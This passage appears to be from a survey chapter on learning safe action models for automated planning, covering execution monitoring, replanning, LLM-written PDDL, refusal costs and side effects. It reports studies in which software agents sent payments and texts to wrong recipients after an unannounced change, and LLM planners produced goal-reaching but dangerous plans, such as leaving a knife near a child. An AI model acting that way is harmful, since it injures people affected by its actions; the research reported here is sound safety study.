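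MOReL can also generalize beyond its data, since its networks' predictions may agree for states that are not in the data. Kidambi and colleagues count this as an advantage over earlier methods, whose guarantees required the data to contain everything the best policy does. But agreement is only evidence that a prediction is right, whereas SAM's conclusion follows from its assumptions. A network trained on three places might or might not correctly predict a trip to a fourth, depending on how its inputs describe places.

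The theorems also differ in how much data they require. Kidambi and colleagues give a number of trajectories that is sufficient for MOReL to match the behaviour in its data. This number grows with 1/d², where *d* is the share of time spent on the rarest combination of state and action in the data. If the records of the large depot include all million combinations, *d* is at most one in a million, and the formula gives more than a trillion trajectories, compared with SAM's bound of 412. MOReL's figure is so high because its theorem must also hold for environments in which every combination follows its own rule.

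SAM loses its advantage if nobody can describe the states and actions in suitable terms. The motion of a robot's leg depends on continuous forces and contacts, which do not reduce to a short list of preconditions and effects. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) applies a version of MOPO to such a problem. It uses a neural network to predict the robot's motion and adds a penalty wherever an ensemble's predictions are uncertain.

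## Detecting model errors during execution: monitoring and replanning

An agent that can observe the results of its actions can also use a model that nobody has proved safe. It plans with the imperfect model, compares what happens with what the plan requires, and replans when the two differ. This works well if the agent detects an error before the error causes damage and can still reach the goal afterwards.

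### What a monitor checks

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, the program that carried out STRIPS plans on the Stanford Research Institute's robot. The robot was a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar and a television camera, and its movements and sensors were both inexact.

For each point in a plan, PLANEX computes the facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes calls this set a kernel. The last kernel contains the goal. Each earlier one contains the next action's preconditions, plus everything in the following kernel that this action does not itself bring about:

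Kᵢ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ add(aᵢ))

These are the kernels for the four-step truck plan from the beginning, in which the package waits at B and has to go to C:

| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck at A, package at B | move from A to B |
| 2 | truck at B, package at B | load |
| 3 | truck at B, package on truck | move from B to C |
| 4 | truck at C, package on truck | unload |
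| 5 | package at C | none, the goal holds |

Before every step, PLANEX looks for the latest kernel that currently holds and executes the action that follows it. If loading fails and the package stays on the ground, kernel 2 still holds, so PLANEX loads again. If a worker has already put the package on the truck, kernel 3 holds and PLANEX skips the loading step. If the package has disappeared from B, no kernel holds and STRIPS has to make a new plan. PLANEX then gives STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal, because one or two extra steps are often enough to get back to the original plan.

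Checking kernels also reveals problems several steps ahead. Kernel 1 requires a package at B, even though driving to B does not. If a worker removes the package while the truck is still at A, and a sensor reports it, the truck does not make a wasted trip.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, noted that replanning after each step would avoid many of these execution problems, but rejected this because it required too much planning. They stored plans with parameters instead of fixed objects, so if a robot finds a door locked, PLANEX may be able to reuse part of the plan with different rooms and doors, without calling the STRIPS planner.

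Fikes illustrates the system with a robot that has to push three boxes together. The robot's map omits one box, puts another in the wrong place and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries again. It then discovers that two of the boxes are already together and skips the push that would have joined them. When it finds the door closed, it plans a route through two other doors.

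All three errors in this scenario concern the state of the world. Fikes guarantees that the rest of a plan will work if its kernel is true and actions have the effects listed in their descriptions. A learned model's descriptions may be wrong, and the kernels then contain the same mistakes. The earlier three-step plan starts by loading the package at B while the truck is at A, because the model's *load* action lacks a precondition. The first kernel requires only "truck at A, package at B", which is true. The loading fails, the kernel is still true, and PLANEX tries to load again. The published algorithm doesn't limit these retries. Replanning wouldn't help either, since the same model and state can produce the same plan.

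A monitor can also compare the predicted effects of each action with the observed ones. Suppose the truck in the earlier fuel example starts with 40 litres and carries 20 tonnes on a journey of two trips. Each trip really uses 10 litres plus one per tonne, but a faulty model leaves out the cargo. It predicts 30 litres after the first trip, and the gauge shows 10. According to the model, 10 litres are enough for the second trip, so the kernel is true and PLANEX would continue. Comparing effects detects the error after the first trip, but if the town has no fuel, the cargo is already stuck there.

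### FF-Replan

Some planners deliberately use a wrong model because it makes planning faster. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that receives the true probabilities of all outcomes and discards them. It turns the problem into a deterministic one, finds a plan with the classical planner Fast-Forward, and executes it until the agent reaches an unexpected state. It then replans from that state with the same simplified model.

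The program has two versions. The single-outcome version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The all-outcomes version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner can in effect choose which outcome occurs.

The single-outcome version won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, ahead of programs that reasoned about the probabilities. On 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, it reached the goal in all 30 trials. Mishaps in these domains, such as dropping a block, cost time but never make the goal unreachable. The remaining problems gave mixed results:

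| Problem | Difficulty | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres, with roadside help | A flat tyre causes a delay | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tyres, without help | A flat tyre with no spare ends the trip | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | A block may destroy the table or another block | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | A faster move is more likely to end in failure | 0 | 11 | 17 |
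| Air travel | Actions must be repeated until they take effect | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The figures are successful trials out of 30. Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version after the competition.

In the air travel problem, the most likely result of trying to finish an action is that nothing happens. The single-outcome model therefore contains no way to complete a flight, so the planner finds no plan. Replanning cannot correct this kind of error, because the agent never acts and so never sees anything unexpected.

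On the 2006 competition problems, the all-outcomes version succeeded in an average of 77% of trials across nine domains, compared with 54% for the official winner. Yoon and colleagues attribute the program's success partly to easy benchmarks. For instance, many trips in the 2006 tyre problems needed no careful choice of route.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) worked out when a planner that ignores probabilities does worse than one that uses them. As treszkai (2018) explains in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, three conditions must all hold for this to happen: several paths lead to the goal, the agent's choices affect which path it takes, and some dead end is avoidable in a non-trivial way. A dead end is avoidable in this sense if at some point the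 agent can choose between two actions that may both lead to the goal, but one carries a higher risk of the dead end.

Little and Thiébaux's smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Passers-by will certainly put the ladder back if asked. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action omits the fall, so the planner chooses to climb down. The all-outcomes model includes the fall as a separate action, but the planner leaves that action out of its plan and still chooses to climb down. In both cases, replanning cannot help if the person falls.

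Setting each outcome's cost to the negative logarithm of its probability solves this example. The climb then has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0. But this method rates a plan by a single chain of outcomes. Suppose one action can reach the goal in ten different ways, each with probability 0.09, and another can reach it in one way with probability 0.5. The planner chooses the second action because 0.5 is greater than 0.09, even though the first succeeds 90% of the time.

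Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) write in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. The best an agent can do then is maximize its chance of reaching the goal. Replanners are still attractive because they are fast, but Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that current ones cannot guarantee that their solutions lead to the goal.

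FF-Replan starts from a correct list of outcomes, and Yoon and colleagues improved its results on exploding blocks by simulating each action several times before choosing one. A learned model, however, may not contain the dangerous outcome. In the earlier flu example, a model learned from three patients predicts that the medicine never causes an allergic reaction. Before a patient with the rare blood type receives the medicine, a monitor checks every precondition in the model and finds them all true, so it detects the error only when the reaction starts. Monitoring catches an error in time if a known precondition is visibly false before the action or if the failed action changes nothing, but not if the first sign of the error is an irreversible effect.

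### Repairing models written by language models

After an unexpected outcome, an agent can also correct its model, as NOAM does after failed actions. Another way to do this is with a language model, which can write PDDL from a description in ordinary language and revise it in response to feedback. What the system learns depends on which events trigger a revision.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, present a system called LLM-DMGR. A language model receives a short description of each action, along with its name and typed parameters, and writes the preconditions and effects. Three kinds of event trigger a repair:

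- A rule-based checker finds a syntax error in an action, such as an undefined type.
- A language model finds an inconsistency, such as two names for the same fact.
- None of the classical planners finds a plan for one sample problem. Two language model agents then analyse the planners' error messages and debate what to change, and a third summarizes their advice for the next version.

The system stops as soon as one planner finds a plan for the sample problem. Liu and colleagues tested the finished models on ten further problems in each of ten domains. With the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash, the planner solved 95% of the problems, compared with 53% when the same language model wrote the PDDL in a single pass. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 93% and 71%. Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects, remained difficult. The planner solved 47% of its problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash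 and 33% with GPT-5-mini, but the competing methods solved none. Without the repairs triggered by planners, the average across all domains fell only to 90% for both language models, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the system.

Liu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a planner found a plan in the generated model, and they did not execute the plans in the true one. The truck model with the missing precondition would pass the same test, because it yields a plan for every delivery, including impossible ones. A failure to find a plan shows only that a model may be too strict, and a repair meant to make the goal reachable can instead make the model too permissive. On average, the generated models contained 97% to 99% of the real preconditions and effects, but the AMLGym results showed that one omission can make every plan fail. In the Movie domain, the planner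 found a plan for every problem even though the models lacked 15% of the real effects.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a prompt for use when a plan turns out to be incorrect. The language model receives the old PDDL, the plan and the trajectory it produced, and has to write new PDDL. This feedback can expose a missing precondition, but only after the plan has been tested, and testing a faulty plan has few consequences in a simulator.

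### When refusing is cheaper than failing

*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists safety, lost opportunities and dead ends among the problems of replanning, and describes conservatism as wasteful. A simple calculation with invented costs illustrates how to weigh these drawbacks.

Suppose a conservative model leaves a share *r* of solvable problems without a plan, at a cost of R each. An unconstrained model finds plans for all of them, but a share *p* of the plans fail, at a cost of C each, which includes the value of the task left undone. If the conservative model's plans never fail, it is cheaper when

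rR < pC

Suppose a warehouse robot has r = 20% and p = 10%, close to the averages for SAM and OffLAM on AMLGym. When the planner finds no plan, a worker fetches the goods, which costs $4. When a plan fails, the worker also has to reset the robot, which brings the cost to $6. Now suppose a medical device that releases a drug has r = 30% and p = 0.1%. A refusal leads to a $500 clinic visit, and a failure causes an injury valued at $1 million.

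| Case | rR | pC | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, every failure harmless | $0.80 | $0.60 | Unconstrained |
| Robot, one failure in 20 also damages goods worth $200 | $0.80 | $1.60 | Conservative |
| Device, no error caught in time | $150 | $1,000 | Conservative |
| Device, nine errors in ten caught in time | $150 | $100 | Unconstrained |

The last row assumes that an error caught in time costs only as much as a clinic visit. Monitoring therefore reduces C, and reduces it a lot if it catches errors early enough. If most of the device's errors are wrong doses, which monitoring cannot undo, the third row is the realistic one. The cost of refusing matters as much. If the patient is far from any clinic and going without the drug costs $50,000 on average, rR rises to $15,000 and the conservative model is the worse choice in both cases.

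The share *r* is easier to measure than *p*, because a user can estimate it without risk by giving the planner problems that people have already solved. Estimating *p* requires either executing plans that may fail or using a simulator that is more accurate than the model.

A system can also use the conservative model first and consider the unconstrained model only when the conservative one finds no plan. The unconstrained model's plan is then worth trying if its probability of failure on such problems is below R/C. For the robot, this limit is 67% if failures are harmless and 25% if some damage goods. For the device without effective monitoring, it is 0.05%. The failure rate on these problems is probably higher than *p*, because they tend to need actions that the traces do not prove safe.

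### Monitoring a safe model

As long as a safe model's assumptions hold, the agent always reaches the state the model predicted, so a monitor finds no mismatch. A mismatch means that a sensor is wrong, someone else has changed the world, or one of the assumptions is false. Comparing whole states is better than comparing kernels for detecting these problems, because a deviation that does not affect the current plan can still reveal a faulty assumption.

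The right response depends on the cause. If a worker has moved the package, the action model is still correct, and the planner can replan with it from the new state under the same guarantee. If the cause is the closed road from the earlier example, which no fluent records, replanning with the same model is no longer safe, because SAM's generalization from other trips was wrong. A cautious system would fall back on the grounded learner's model. If the monitor cannot distinguish the two causes, the system should at least stop using the action until someone has checked it.

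Stern and Juba's nano-bots lack the computing power to replan, so a monitor could only trigger a response the designers had prepared, such as closing the drug reservoir. Closing it would prevent further doses, but the patient would already have received the first wrong one.

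## What a sound plan does not guarantee

The proof that a safe model's plans work assumes that the environment follows an action model of the right form, written in the recorded fluents. A plan can fail if this assumption is false, even though the learner made no mistake. When the assumption holds, the plan reaches its goal but may still do damage on the way.

### A condition that no fluent records

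Suppose the truck runs on a battery that was charged in every trace, but the states record only where the truck and the package are. SAM learns that a truck only needs to be at a place to leave it. If the battery is flat when the planner sends the truck from A to B, the truck does not move.

A fluent for the missing fact, here charged(?truck), would have prevented the failure, as with the closed road. But the flat battery is harder to deal with, because the same recorded state can now lead to two different results, so the recorded fluents cannot express a true model. The learned model passes every test for being "safe", but the theorem does not apply to it. Using the grounded learner instead does not help, since even a plan that repeats a recorded trace step by step fails.

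The planner can also cause such a failure itself. Suppose the truck's full battery lasts for four trips, and every trace starts with a full battery and contains at most three trips. In the learned model, a trip uses up nothing that the next trip needs, so the planner may put six trips into one plan, and the truck stops after the fourth. More traces of the same kind would not change the model.

Leaving out properties of objects has the same effect. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) describes a planner that lacks the property "liquid container" and so may pour milk from a bottle onto a sandwich. SAM would allow this too if people had only poured milk into cups and no fluent or type distinguished cups from sandwiches.

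A system can detect such a gap if it has records of failures. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill. If its current model predicts success for both, its fluents don't capture the difference. The system then prompts a foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network, for a new fluent that does, and keeps the fluent if it helps to explain all the recorded attempts. SAM's traces contain only successes, so they never provide such a pair. An empty version space can also reveal a missing fluent, but only after an action has failed.

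### Rules that changed after the recording

Traces can be complete and correct but out of date. In an example from *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), an agent has to walk along a row of cells and turn on a light at the end, but after deployment it meets a door that is missing from its planning model. A safe model learned before the door was installed would fail in the same way.

New traces do not necessarily correct a safe model. Suppose trucks now need a permit to drive, and the states record which trucks have one. In the old traces, trucks without permits drove too, so SAM deleted the permit precondition. Every successful trip since the change has involved a truck with a permit, but SAM never restores a precondition it has deleted. Someone has to notice that the rule changed, find out when, and run SAM again without the older traces.

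Some changes leave an action executable but alter what it does. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) reports tests of software agents that reuse stored experience, in an environment that changed without notice. Agents that retrieved old solutions took irreversible actions on the wrong target in 143 episodes (16.8%) after the change, and in none before it. For example, they sent payments to outdated recipients and texts to phone numbers that now belonged to someone else. A memory system introduced in the paper reduced the 143 cases to one. These agents do not learn action models, but they also rely on the world working as it did when the records were made.

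### Plans that work and do harm

Suppose a robot must go from the kitchen to the hall, and a vase stands in its way. The states record the robot's position but nothing about the vase. The robot knocks the vase over and arrives in the hall. Unlike the battery, the vase violates no assumption of safe learning. The robot's position changes exactly as predicted, so a monitor that compares all the fluents finds nothing wrong.

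Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) use the vase in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* to discuss goals that leave out something people care about. They expect learned models to make such goals more common, because someone who writes a model by hand has to think about the situation it describes. They list six ways this can happen. A safe model rules out only one of them, in which the model wrongly shows a side effect as impossible, and only for recorded fluents. A person may still not think of the side effect, misunderstand what a fluent refers to, not know which fluents exist, or expect the planner to have common sense. The model may also have no fluent for the side effect, as with the vase, and then nobody can directly tell the planner to avoid it.

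A plan can also cause harm when the model contains all the relevant facts. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks for robots. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach. The robot can avoid this by putting it in a drawer, which takes two more actions.

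Each language model received the preconditions and ordinary effects of all actions, along with facts such as whether a child is near the table, but not the conditions under which an action is dangerous. A program later used these conditions to check whether each plan reached the goal and whether it triggered a danger. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The table lists the five models that found a valid plan for more than 90% of these tasks.

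| Language model | Tasks with a valid plan | Valid plans that are also safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 high | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

The best planner, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous plan for 28.3%. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of valid plans by about 27 percentage points, but raised the share of plans that avoided danger, valid or not, by only 4.5 points. The tests date from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

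The valid but dangerous plans are sound in the sense used for safe models, since they execute and reach the goal. A classical planner would not filter them out, because the description it receives contains no information about danger. In a typical DESPITE task, the safe reference plan is one action longer than the unsafe one, so a planner that minimises plan length would choose the unsafe one.

### Adding constraints during planning

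Juba's answer to harmful plans is to have the planner enforce constraints. The agent passes through exactly the predicted states, so any constraint the planner enforces also holds during execution. Juba considers this a satisfactory solution to the learning part of safe execution, although a planner still has to solve the constrained planning problem. In their work on conditional effects, Mordoch and colleagues cite this benefit as one reason for calling such models safe.

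In the knife example, the constraint would be that the knife is never on the table while a child is near it. Planning languages and algorithms for such constraints exist. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) developed methods for keeping a given formula false throughout a plan. Their planner learns during its search to recognise states from which it can no longer avoid the forbidden condition.

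*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a constraint. In a block-stacking task, a classical planner found a plan that reached the goal but stacked two blocks in the wrong order, which would have made blocks collide. A language model trained to respect such constraints ordered the blocks safely. On a real robot arm, a sequence with the same kind of mistake led to a collision, while the safe plan did not.

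Juba's argument holds only if the fluents can express the harm and someone has thought to forbid it. The first condition fails for the vase. The second is the problem in the knife task, where the planner has all the relevant facts but no rule that connects them.

The danger must also appear in the states between actions. If a truck crosses a school playground on its way from A to B, the model contains only the states with the truck at A and at B, so a rule against being on the playground would never apply. Safety also requires that nobody else changes the relevant facts. If the knife is on the table and the child is in another room, the constraint holds, but the child can walk in later.

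Constraints can also increase how often the planner finds no plan. The proof of approximate completeness relies on the demonstrator's own solution usually being a plan in the learned model. A constraint that the demonstrators ignored may rule out that solution, and then ε no longer bounds how often the planner finds nothing. The bound still holds if the demonstrators always respected the constraint.

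A planner can avoid some side effects that nobody has listed. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) suggest minimising the number of fluents that a plan changes beyond what its goal specifies, or the number of goals that it prevents others from achieving. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily squares. If the truck drives straight to a factory, a beaver and a raccoon can no longer achieve any of their three possible goals. If it cleans three squares on the way, they lose only one.

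This works only if the model has a fluent for oil, and Klassen and colleagues note that hand-written domains often lack such fluents. Recording more facts would help, but it slows safe learning because each new fluent is another candidate precondition. In the truck domain, adding oil(?place) creates four more parameter-bound fluents, two for *move* and one each for *load* and *unload*. With ε = δ = 5%, SAM's bound rises from 412 traces to 588.

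### When the planner finds no plan

As mentioned earlier, almost a third of the problems that a planner with a safe model refuses may have a solution. The figure comes from a calculation by Stern and Juba, in which a share μ of all problems have a solution and the planner fails on a share ε of those. For 1,000 problems with μ = 90% and ε = 5%, this gives

| | Plan found | No plan found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
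| Solvable | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |

Of the 145 problems without a plan, 45 have a solution, which is 31%. In general,

P(solvable | no plan found) = εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

The theorem gives ε as an upper limit, so the 31% is an upper limit too. This figure depends heavily on μ, the share of problems that are solvable. With the same ε, it is about 5% if μ is 50%, and 83% if μ is 99%. In a depot where nearly every order can be delivered, a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the order can't be delivered, and usually means that the model is too strict.

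To keep this probability at or below γ, ε must not exceed the limit given earlier, which comes from solving εμ ≤ γ(1 − μ + εμ) for ε. For μ = 90% and γ = 5%, the limit is 0.585%, which raises SAM's bound for the truck domain from 412 traces to about 3,500. Stern and Juba's stricter published formula gives 0.529%, which requires about 10% more traces.

These calculations assume that the demonstrator could solve every solvable problem. For traces from a planner with limited time or memory, Stern and Juba define μ as the share of problems that this planner could solve. Some of the 100 problems in the "unsolvable" row may then have a solution, so more than 31% of the refused problems may be solvable.

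### When the problems change

If a depot's orders change but its actions work as before, its plans remain sound, though ε no longer limits the share of orders for which the planner fails to find a plan. Suppose frozen goods make up 4% of orders and the planner fails on all of them but no others, which is consistent with ε = 5%. If frozen goods later make up 40% of orders, the planner fails on 40%. More generally, if no kind of problem becomes more than *c* times as common as before, the planner fails on at most *c*ε of the solvable problems. It may fail on every problem of a kind that never occurred before.

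Neither guarantee covers the cost of a plan. Suppose every truck that used the motorway in the traces had a toll badge, although the motorway is free and no badge is needed. The model that SAM learns requires a badge for the motorway, so a truck without one has to take a longer road. An optimal planner finds the cheapest plan that the learned model allows, which may cost far more than the cheapest plan that works in reality. If a delivery is worthwhile only below a certain cost, the user has to add this limit to the problem.

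### Why transitions need action labels

All these guarantees also depend on action labels. Without them, a safe learner can do little more than repeat its data. For example, in two of the three truck traces, the truck drives from A to B, once with the package still at A and once with the package on board. The learner can drop the condition on the package only because both transitions have the label move(A, B), which means the same action worked in both states.

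Without labels, the transitions could belong to two different actions, one that requires the package to be at A and another that requires it to be on the truck. The learner has to allow for this possibility with every transition, so it can guarantee only the eight combinations of state and action in the traces, while SAM can guarantee 30. The unlabelled transitions can still be combined into new plans if their states match, but the learner cannot apply any of them to a new state.

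Juba suggests that further assumptions might solve this problem, for example that there are a limited number of actions and each has an effect that distinguishes it from the others. If an engineer confirms that only *load* can put a package on a truck, the learner can group all transitions in which this happens and compare the states before them.

Labels can carry so much information that a learner may not need to see the states. SIFT, an earlier algorithm by Gösgens and colleagues, recognises a possible fluent by which actions change it. For instance, "the agent is at *c*" changes only when the agent moves to or from *c*. SIFT needs sufficiently varied traces, and it assumes that actions never add facts that are already true or delete facts that are already false. It also needs very detailed labels. In a sliding-tile puzzle, each label must name the tile, its current position and its next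 one. Gösgens and colleagues point out that writing such labels often requires already knowing the model that the program is supposed to learn.
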